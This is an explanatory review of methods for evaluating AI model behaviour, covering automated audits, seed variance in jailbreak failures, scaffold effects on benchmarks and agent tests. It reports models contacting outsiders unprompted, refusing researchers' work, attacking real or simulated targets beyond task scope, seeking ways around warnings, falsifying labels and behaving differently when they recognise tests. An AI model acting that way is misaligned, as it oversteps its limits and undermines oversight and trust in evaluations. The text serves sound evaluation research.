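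Varying the scenario then shows how wide a range of contexts the model fails in. It also shows which details matter, which a single transcript can't. Anthropic varied the scenario after noticing that target models acting as agents in fictional companies sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. They did this much more often when they worked autonomously towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing, and less often when the company's leaders seemed uninvolved. Dramatic hints, such as a note that the regulator must not find out, had a measurable effect only on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1.

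An evaluator checks realism by looking for anything in the conversation that would not occur in real use. Anthropic found messages dated 2024 in a test of a model that may have been trained on later data. The auditor's invented users also asked 5.8 times as many questions per message as people in a collection of real chats. Leading questions are a more serious problem. When the auditor asked whether any authorities should know about the wrongdoing, it tested whether the target would follow a suggestion rather than act without one. If the failure disappears when the evaluator removes such a prompt, the test has shown that the target is suggestible.

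The share of audits that find a failure does not measure how often the model fails in deployment. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many seed scenarios could plausibly produce the behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If 30 of 100 scenarios produce a failure, adding 100 scenarios on unrelated topics can halve the rate to 15% without any change in the model.

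To estimate how often a model will fail in deployment, the evaluator has to describe the failing region well enough to recognise it in real traffic. If one request in 50,000 falls in that region and the model fails on 40% of those requests, the region contributes eight failures per million requests, in addition to any failures elsewhere.

### What an empty search shows

When a search finds no failures, the rule of three's upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the conversations this auditor would write from these seeds. It doesn't apply to real traffic or to what a better auditor might find with the same budget.

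Some of the conversations may not have tested anything. In Anthropic's first trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor confused its role with the target's about 10% of the time, and about 30% of its transcripts had at least one malformed tool call. Making scenarios more realistic can cause a similar problem. After such changes in Petri 2.0, several targets took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the opportunity to misbehave, which now came later and among more mundane material. An evaluator should therefore report in how many conversations the target noticed a real opportunity to misbehave.

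Running the same search on models with a known fault shows what the search can detect. Gupta and colleagues used hidden system prompts to give models ten unusual behaviours, and Bloom distinguished these models from ordinary ones for nine of the behaviours. For the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model showed the behaviour about as often as the prompted one.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two benign ones. Three out of three is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test, with 56 models that have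 implanted behaviours and don't admit to them when asked.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after some trigger. Running more conversations helps only if some of them include those conditions. Readers can better judge a search that finds no failures if the evaluator publishes the seeds, the numbers of conversations and branches, the auditor's instructions, and the results on models with planted faults.

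### Do failures in contrived scenarios count?

The best evidence against using contrived scenarios comes from Anthropic's audits. The target models sometimes reported a company to outsiders for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, even though the scenario made clear this was harmless. Anthropic takes this as support for the hypothesis that the models were playing a role in a story where exposing the company was the natural next step. If so, the test partly measures how a model continues a story. A persistent auditor might also get some bad behaviour out of almost any model, and then finding one failure wouldn't distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. And a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

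The argument for contrived scenarios is that the most dangerous situations are themselves unusual. Souly and colleagues point out that many risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for, so even a faithful simulation may look like a test. If evaluators wait for such a situation to occur naturally, they may not see the failure until it has caused harm. Strange contexts also turn up among billions of requests, and malicious users can create them. An agent with a working email account could damage a company by reporting it for dumping clean water, whether or not the agent was playing a role.

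There is also some evidence that behaviour found in these scenarios occurs in real work. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help the UK institute's staff with their own research, once when the task was only to format text describing the test scenarios. Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal.

How much a contrived failure proves depends on the claim. One reproducible case, even in a contrived scenario, refutes the claim that an agent never contacts outsiders without permission. To show that agents are likely to do this in ordinary offices, an evaluator would need to find the behaviour in realistic conditions too. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on to Petri that helps make tests more realistic by running the target inside real coding agents, such as Claude Code, with their own system prompts and tools.

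Evaluators can also test directly how much of the behaviour comes from the way the story is told, by pairing each scenario with a version that has the same secrecy and drama but no wrongdoing. If the target acts equally often in both, the wrongdoing isn't what prompts it. In Anthropic's comparison, targets acted less often in the harmless version but sometimes still acted, which suggests that they responded to both the wrongdoing and the storytelling.

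## Comparing models from repeated training runs

The searches and tests described so far examine one checkpoint, a single saved set of weights. If people use that checkpoint, its failures matter whatever caused them. But developers also use such tests to judge a training recipe, for instance to decide whether a new safety dataset makes models refuse more harmful requests. A conclusion about the recipe holds only if another model trained the same way would behave the same, and testing one checkpoint can't show whether it would.

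*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data held out from training. Developers often treat these models as equivalent, but the models can behave differently in real use.

Studying this in language models requires many copies that differ only in their seed. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) supplied 25 copies of BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models that write text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was steady across seeds, apart from two runs whose training loss had jumped suddenly, but individual answers were less steady. Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions was about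 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With four options chosen about equally often, two copies gave the same answer roughly five times in eight.

None of these models had learned to refuse requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether retrained copies of a model that does refuse would fail on the same prompts.

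### 150 models from 25 recipes

The study started from DataDecide, a public collection of models with 1 billion parameters. The collection covers 25 data recipes, each a source of text with its own rules for filtering and mixing. Each recipe has three runs of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and each run has a different seed. The seed sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same post-training twice, using seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. The post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests.

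Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past the refusal training. The researchers drew 20 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1, and a judge model called WildGuard marked the refusals. Here, a prompt's failure probability is the share of coherent answers that were not refusals. For every pair of models, they correlated the two lists of failure probabilities.

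Sampling noise lowers such a correlation, because refusals vary between repeats, as Larsen found. Even two identical models would not reach 1 with 20 answers per prompt. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula from 1904,

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}},$$

where $r$ is the observed correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the reliabilities of the two models' measurements. Reliability is again the share of the measured variance that is real, here between prompts instead of systems. With 20 answers per prompt it is

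$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\mathrm{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/20},$$

so it is high when the between-context variance is large. To estimate it, the researchers split each model's answers into two halves of ten and correlated the two sets of rates. If that correlation is $h$, the reliability for all 20 answers is $2h/(1+h)$. For example, $h = 0.90$ gives a reliability of 0.947. Two models with that reliability and an observed correlation of 0.80 would have a corrected correlation of about 0.84.

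### Which prompts fail

The table compares three kinds of pair: models that share a pretraining run and differ only in the post-training seed, models that share a recipe but come from different pretraining runs, and models from different recipes.

| | Same pretraining run | Same recipe, new run | Different recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Failure rate on the other model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to that model's own | 0.994 | 0.931 | 0.919 |
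| Prompts that fail at least 90% of the time on one model and also on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the fall in correlation comes with a new pretraining run, and changing the data as well adds little. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 recipes. When the researchers replaced one recipe's safety examples with other public data, the gap between models that share a run and models that share only a recipe barely changed (0.178 against 0.175).

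The paper's title is stronger than these figures support. On one model's worst tenth of prompts, a retrained copy failed 93% as often as that model did. The researchers chose the worst prompts using one half of the answers and scored them on the other. A tenth chosen at random would give a figure only slightly above half, because the average failure rate, as scored by the judge, was 53%. A prompt that reliably makes one copy fail is therefore likely to make another fail too.

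Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of template and request on these prompts, leaving only the interaction, the gap between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a recipe grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The success of a particular combination is thus much more specific to one pretraining run than the general success of a template or request.

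This matters when an evaluator ranks attacks. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs of models that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs of the same recipe. A tiny difference can change which template ranks first, and each template's score comes from only 5 to 24 prompts, so larger leads are more informative. When one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order was reversed 25.3% of the time on a retrained copy, compared with 2.2% on a model from the same run. A developer who blocks only the most effective attack found on one checkpoint may therefore miss the most effective attack on the next.

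The judge is the weakest part of the evidence. WildGuard missed many refusals, and after checking its labels by hand, the researchers lowered their estimate of the average failure rate from 53% to 28%. They also labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. With these labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models that shared a run. With the judge's labels for the same answers, it was 0.203 higher. The judge's errors therefore don't explain the whole effect, but the 95% interval for the figure from human labels is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294.

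### How often models fail

The recipe mattered more for the overall failure rate, accounting for 49% of its variance across models. The base model within its recipe accounted for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

This is consistent with the correlations, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If a recipe raises the failure probability of every prompt by ten points, the model's average rises by ten points while its correlation with the other models stays the same. Changing the post-training seed has nearly this effect. In a check on a related model, OLMo 2 1B, Chang and colleagues changed only the seed of the last post-training stage. Across three seeds, the refusal rate on one set of prompts ranged from 46.6% to 52.9%, but the per-prompt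 correlations stayed at 0.98 or above.

Testing one model per recipe is a poor way to compare recipes. It gave the opposite order to the average of all six models in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's rate estimated its recipe's rate with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the standard deviation between recipes (3.5 points). Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

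Repeating only the post-training helps less. With $n_b$ base models and $n_s$ post-training seeds for each, the variance of the estimated rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n_b} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_b n_s},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between base models and $\sigma_s^2$ the variance between post-training seeds. Dividing the squared error of 3.44 points in the ratio 32 to 19 makes $\sigma_b$ about 2.7 points and $\sigma_s$ about 2.1. Even unlimited post-training of one base model would therefore leave an error of about 2.7 points.

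### Training again from the same seed

Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, starting from identical weights and using the same data in the same order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other. For that recipe, the average was 0.814 between models from different seeds and 0.985 between models that shared a pretraining run.

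The likely cause is again the order in which graphics processors add numbers. In a short test, the weights of two such runs already differed after the first training step. By the end of a full run, the distance between the rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. In two further runs, sharing only the initial weights or only the data order with another run did not detectably increase the correlation.

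The small advantage of sharing a seed may be due to chance. On harmless prompts, copies from the same seed agreed less than copies from different seeds (0.819 versus 0.851), and the study's intervals account for the choice of prompts but not the choice of runs. In any case, checking a safety result requires the model's weights, because a published seed isn't enough to recreate the model.

### Noise from fine-tuning

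Most people who adapt a model do so by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing any questions about safety. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five seeds. Their harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe instructions that a model carries out.

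Llama's score after four passes through Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. Fraser and colleagues give this range while discussing answers at a temperature of 0.7, where sampling noise adds to training noise. With 440 instructions, the standard error from sampling is at most two points, so five models with the same true rate would span less than five points on average. The seed therefore probably explains part of the nine-point range, although this was the widest range the researchers found.

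Their main conclusion was much more stable. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, whichever seed they used. An evaluator can attribute that increase to the procedure, but not a particular score such as 0.82. The content of the data also mattered, because Llama became far less harmful when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the same questions instead of the datasets' answers.

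Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found similar noise in the accuracy of a larger model. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same questions, with no randomness in how they generated answers. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training noise as roughly twice the sampling error of 3.4 points from the choice of 1,000 questions.

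Three runs can't establish that ratio, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low-scoring run also left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of its drop. Other behaviour hardly varied between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, with a median length between 132 and 152 words. Researchers therefore have to measure training noise separately for each behaviour, and can't assume that an estimate for accuracy also holds for refusals.

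Kirouane and Petrocheilos also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes 90% of the time, at the usual 5% threshold, each recipe needs about

$$n = 21\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per recipe. With the 3.44 points from Chang and colleagues' study, a five-point difference in failure rate would take about ten pretraining runs of each recipe.

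Small differences in the fine-tuning data can also change a model's behaviour. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. The researchers reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the data. At first, a few well-behaved examples appeared to undo the misalignment almost immediately. After they normalised the data while keeping its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. An evaluator who blames a failure on a type of training data should therefore also vary the form of that data.

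### What small models show about large ones

Larger models might agree more across seeds. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much the next-token probabilities of the PolyPythias models differed between seeds. At every size, the probabilities diverged early in training, when the models began to use context. They then slowly converged in the larger models, but never in the smallest. On rare tokens, models trained from different seeds were less alike at the end of training than before it began.

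This gives some reason to expect large models to agree on ordinary text, but less on jailbreaks, which are often unusual text. In Chang and colleagues' study, the correlation between copies with different pretraining seeds was 0.784 at 150 million parameters, 0.770 at 300 million and 0.814 at 1 billion. There is no steady trend across these three sizes, so we can't extrapolate to models hundreds of times larger.

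The 1-billion-parameter models failed on at least a quarter of the jailbreak answers, even after the correction for the judge's errors. A larger, deployed model may fail on very few, and the study can't show whether failures that rare would recur in a retrained copy.

Later training can matter more than the pretraining run. Chang and colleagues note that in earlier work on BERT models, changing the fine-tuning seed affected task predictions more than changing the pretraining seed did. Researchers need to compare the two effects for the specific behaviour they are studying.

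### When retraining costs too much

Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours on H200 chips to pretrain one of the 1-billion-parameter models again, about 30 to post-train it, and about two to generate and judge the answers. Other researchers pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds, using about 15,000 GPU-hours for each on the older A100 chip. Most evaluators can't afford that much computing, so they need substitutes for repeated pretraining.

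Repeating post-training on the same base model is the most direct way to measure how much the overall failure rate varies between post-training seeds, but it gives little evidence about which prompts would fail after a new pretraining run. If the same jailbreaks work on five post-trained copies of one base model, this is mostly evidence about that base model.

Checkpoints saved during training can also substitute for repeated runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters for *Signal and Noise*, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared the spread of scores between these runs with the spread over the last few checkpoints of a single run. Benchmarks that were noisy by one measure tended to be noisy by the other, with an $R^2$ of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Developers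 can therefore use the final checkpoints of one run to identify average scores that are too noisy to trust, without training more models.

These results cover accuracy on benchmarks, not refusals of single prompts. Neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, so they may agree on individual jailbreaks almost as closely as two post-trained copies of the same base model do. Comparing neighbouring checkpoints also can't show how often a training run goes badly wrong, as one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three runs did.

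An evaluator can also make small changes to the weights, for example by adding random noise or storing them less precisely. This shows whether a failure depends on the exact weights, which is useful if the developer plans to compress the model. But it is a poor substitute for retraining. In Chang and colleagues' study, the weights of two runs with different seeds were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.0004, so a small change to one model's weights leaves them far from the other's.

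For jailbreaks, a different base model may be more informative. Models from different recipes had a correlation of 0.779, nearly as high as the 0.811 for retrained copies. An evaluator could give the same post-training to a few existing base models of similar size and test the jailbreaks on each. Attacks that work on all of them are more likely to still work after retraining. However, all the models in the study had the same architecture, and the correlation may be lower between models from different developers.

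### When to measure again after an update

Two models that pass the same tests may respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took one partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained six versions of it, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source, such as web pages, mathematics or discussions of unsafe requests. They then gave all six the same instruction training, after which the models' scores for refusal, capability and following instructions were within about one point of each other.

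Next, all six went through the same preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that raters preferred. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32.2 points in the version trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the version trained on safety text. Safety text helped only if it came last. The effect nearly disappeared when the added text was a few hundredths of a per cent of the model's earlier training text, so it may not appear in models trained on trillions of tokens. The large drop in both versions is the more practical concern, because the preference data was an ordinary dataset for making assistants more helpful.

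Evaluators have to measure a safety result again after any training stage that changes the weights, even one with no harmful data. How much to repeat depends on the change. If a developer repeats the post-training of the same base model with only a new seed, the earlier list of jailbreaks is still a good test set, but the overall failure rate needs a new estimate. If the developer fine-tunes on new data, the evaluator should run the old prompts on the model before and after fine-tuning, and search for new failures. After a new pretraining run, the evaluator should do a full search even if the data and the scores are the same, because the strongest attack has probably changed.

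Outside evaluators may not know whether a developer has replaced the base model or fine-tuned the old one again. Using only a model's failure rates, Chang and colleagues identified its pretraining run from 75 candidates every time with 3,211 prompts, and 98% of the time with 50 chosen at random. A small fixed set of prompts might therefore reveal a new base model. However, they showed this only for models with the same post-training recipe, and fine-tuning the old base model differently might change its failure rates enough to make it look like a new one.

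## When the deployed system differs from the tested one

A model can also behave differently with the same weights when the software around it, called a scaffold, changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another.

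The Standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry its own notes from one move to the next, but not its hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter scaffold keeps that reasoning and replaces the older parts of a long conversation with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

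| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The scaffolds' scores differ by 36 points at maximum effort and by about 80 at low effort. Changing the effort moves the score by 45 points in the Standard scaffold but by only three in the other, which has almost no room for improvement. An evaluator who varied the effort in only one scaffold would badly misjudge its effect in the other, however many repeats they ran.

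OpenAI had already looked for the cause in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

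Comparing scores from different scaffolds credits the model with gains that come from the software. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects its earlier coverage and gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings it uses in its own products, which also give its models higher scores. That is the right test for someone who will use those products. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold is better for comparing models from different companies, and a business that builds its own scaffold needs to test with that scaffold.

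### What can change after the test

Most changes between the tested system and the deployed one require tests with more perturbations of a familiar kind and also expose the model to contexts that no test has sampled, though some changes do only one of these.

| Change | What more perturbations can cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Prompts that customers use now | Prompts that customers write later |
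| Tools | Reworded, reordered or faulty results from known tools | Whatever a live tool brings back |
| Memory | Different retention settings, planted notes | What an agent stores over months of use |
| Long conversations | Replays of real conversations | Conversations that the new model steers |
| Safety filters | Runs with each filter on and off | Attacks designed around the filter |
| Other agents | Scripted messages from a simulated agent | Groups whose members react to each other |
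| Model update | The old tests on the new weights | Failures that only the new weights have |

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) measures the effect of a single policy in the system prompt. OpenAI ran models in simulated offices with email, browsers and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. The policy, which users get by default, tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. It cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Sol's rate was therefore more than five times Astra's without the policy, and less than three times with it. Testing more prompts covers this kind of change well, as long as someone supplies the prompts that customers use.

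A live tool is much harder to cover. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests hacking ability in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. According to OpenAI, AISI turned on live internet access in one such test so that agents could download tools. The task named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of those actions, and Sol took some. However many times an evaluator reworded the task in a sealed range, the test would never include a real person whom the agent might deceive.

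Memory also makes a deployed agent differ from the tested one over time. Pan and colleagues point out that a persistent agent's behaviour depends on its stored task lists, permissions and credentials, and on the lasting effects of its earlier actions. Attackers can also plant false entries in its memory. A test that begins with an empty memory covers only the agent's early behaviour, before any of this has built up.

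To test long conversations, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra and Sol each write that turn, while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This method tests models in contexts that nobody would think to invent. But other models wrote the earlier responses in those conversations, so the method can't show whether fifty turns of Astra's own responses would make such actions more or less likely.

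Agents in a group create contexts for one another. METR's August 2026 report described groups of OpenAI's agents that had behaved in July in ways that single-agent tests had not shown. OpenAI has since given agents a simulated message board where they are urged to misbehave. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and Astra in 27%. OpenAI concedes that none of its measurements cover agents that work for the same user in the same scaffold, although its staff had noticed such agents communicating. A group's failure rate is also hard to calculate from the failure rates of its members. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which copies of the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the chance that they all fail.

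A developer can update a model's weights without changing its name, and retrained copies may fail on different prompts. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. Outside testers often see a version from before the release. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had a near-final version of Astra for three days.

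### Simulated attacks with the filters off

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. The model faced a hard cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool result, so no attack could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

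AISI ran Astra with its cyber classifiers off, so the test did not measure how often these filters, which OpenAI designed to block this kind of activity, would succeed. If they stopped 90% of the attacks and Astra made no further attempts, the rate would fall to 2.9%. But a blocked model may try something else. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra looked for a way around a warning or an access restriction in 19% of runs, and Sol did so in 64%. An evaluator would have to run the whole system with its filters on to find the rate in the public product.

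The task's stated scope and the absence of a person also mattered. In results that OpenAI published on 3 September, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the task didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when it ruled out internet access more explicitly. (The first figure, 12%, is well below the later 29.2%, so those two figures probably come from different versions of the test and shouldn't be pooled.) When Astra asked for permission, as it often did, an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, whereas a real user might have refused.

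The 29.2% rate also comes only from cybersecurity challenges, which most people never ask a model to solve. But it shows that the training had not removed the behaviour, which matters to anyone who runs the model with weaker filters or gives an agent vague limits.

### When a model recognises the test

AISI defines evaluation awareness as a model's recognising that it is under test and changing its behaviour as a result. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $f_r$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_u$ its failure rate in the others. The test measures

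$$f = a f_r + (1-a) f_u,$$

while the operator mostly wants $f_u$. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it takes the situation for real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the runs, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true one. Adding more variants of the same kind makes the 0.2% more precise without bringing it any closer to 2%.

Recent models often mention tests in their reasoning. Apollo Research found such remarks in 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort and 41.1% at extra-high effort, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model often recognised the tests and the time for testing was short.

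Building tests from real work reduces the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's advantage. Astra could still have recognised tests without saying so, and OpenAI also reports that it is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

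OpenAI also checked the realism by showing Sol the original and the replayed version of a task and asking which was real. Sol picked the replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This check is useful, but Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the supply-chain test, Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that nobody can get hurt, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then acted outside their limits. A model that makes this mistake could do in real use what it did in the test.

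### Does the behaviour belong to the model or to the situation?

On one view, a model has stable dispositions, such as staying within limits, and a broad enough sample of situations will reveal them. Petrova and Burden's finding that a single factor explained 60% of the variance in models' average scores fits this view. On another, a failure rate describes a model in a particular situation, so a model that stays within limits in one setting may exceed them in the next. Astra and Sol provide evidence for both views.

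| Behaviour | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a planted target outside its task | 0% | 55.4% |
| Looks for a way around a warning | 19% | 64% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 0% | 52% |
| Falsifies data labels in Apollo Research's scenario | 0.17% | 36% |
| Gets a serious flag in replayed Codex work | 0.063% | 0.135% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 29.2% | 6.3% |

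Astra does better in five of the six comparisons, as we would expect if it had a stable disposition. OpenAI built some of these tests after it had finished training Astra, so it couldn't have trained the model on them. Astra does worse in the last row, even though that row and the first both concern hard hacking tasks with a tempting target out of bounds. Ability could explain part of this difference, because the last row counts completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of those it starts. But AISI also saw other unsanctioned attack activity more often in Astra, such as inventing false identities, so ability may not explain all of it.

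Six comparisons chosen by three organisations can't settle the question. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is more systematic. It changes 12 features of the environment, six of them strategic, and estimates how much each one affects unsanctioned behaviour. It also uses different data to pick out an effect than to measure it. This answers a complaint, which AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges, that red-teamers find bad behaviour because they go looking for it.

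An experiment to separate the two views would run several models of similar ability through dozens of kinds of situation, with several wordings and repeats of each. The researchers would have to choose the situations before seeing any results. Let $\sigma_m^2$ be the variance between the models' average failure rates, and $\sigma_{ms}^2$ the variance of the model-by-situation interaction. With enough repeats, an average over $k$ random kinds of situation ranks the models with a reliability of

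$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_{ms}^2/k}.$$

This is Anand's coefficient with situations in place of judges. If dispositions dominate, the coefficient is high even for $k = 1$, and results from half of the situations will predict results from the other half. If the interaction variance is four times the variance between models, one kind of situation gives a reliability of only 0.2, but 16 kinds give 0.8. A broad test could then rank the models well but still predict poorly what any of them will do in one particular office.

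The experiment would cover only situations that researchers can stage. To check whether its results extend to real use, researchers would have to compare the failure rates it predicts with those that monitors find after release, for several models and several kinds of work. The best evidence for dispositions would be if a model's average failure rate in the tests predicts its failure rate in kinds of work that the tests left out.

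### What to record and when to test again

A result is usable later only if someone can tell whether the system has changed since. The record needs to include:

- the exact checkpoint, and whether it is the released one;
- the full system prompt and the task wording, including any statement of scope;
- the reasoning effort, the sampling settings and the limits on tokens and time;
- the scaffold's version, and what it does with old reasoning and long histories;
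- each tool, whether it was live or simulated, and what the network allowed;
- each filter and monitor, and whether it was on;
- the reply the model received when it asked for permission;
- the contents of its memory at the start, and any other agents it could reach;
- the number of runs started and the number completed.

Results are hard to compare when a report omits details such as reasoning effort. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test inspired by the July incident. The 55.4% in the table comes from the system card and applies at maximum reasoning effort. Without knowing that setting, a reader who measures 50% on a new model can't tell whether it did better or worse than Sol.

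The record should describe the environment as it was, which may differ from what the evaluator intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had broken into a simulated company network in every completed run. A mistake in the router's settings let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they didn't have to break into its outer machines first. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features because it worked badly in the simulation. AISI published these details with the result, so readers can judge how far the result applies to their own networks.

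Any change to an item on the list is a reason to test again, starting with the behaviours it could affect. Pan and colleagues also count changes to the documents that a system retrieves, and they treat every lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version. A system may also need retesting while its configuration stays the same, if monitoring shows a kind of request that the test lacked, an incident reveals a new kind of failure, or someone finds a fault in the test. For example, AISI based its supply-chain test on attacks that models had recently made on real software projects, and OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions after finding a misconfiguration.

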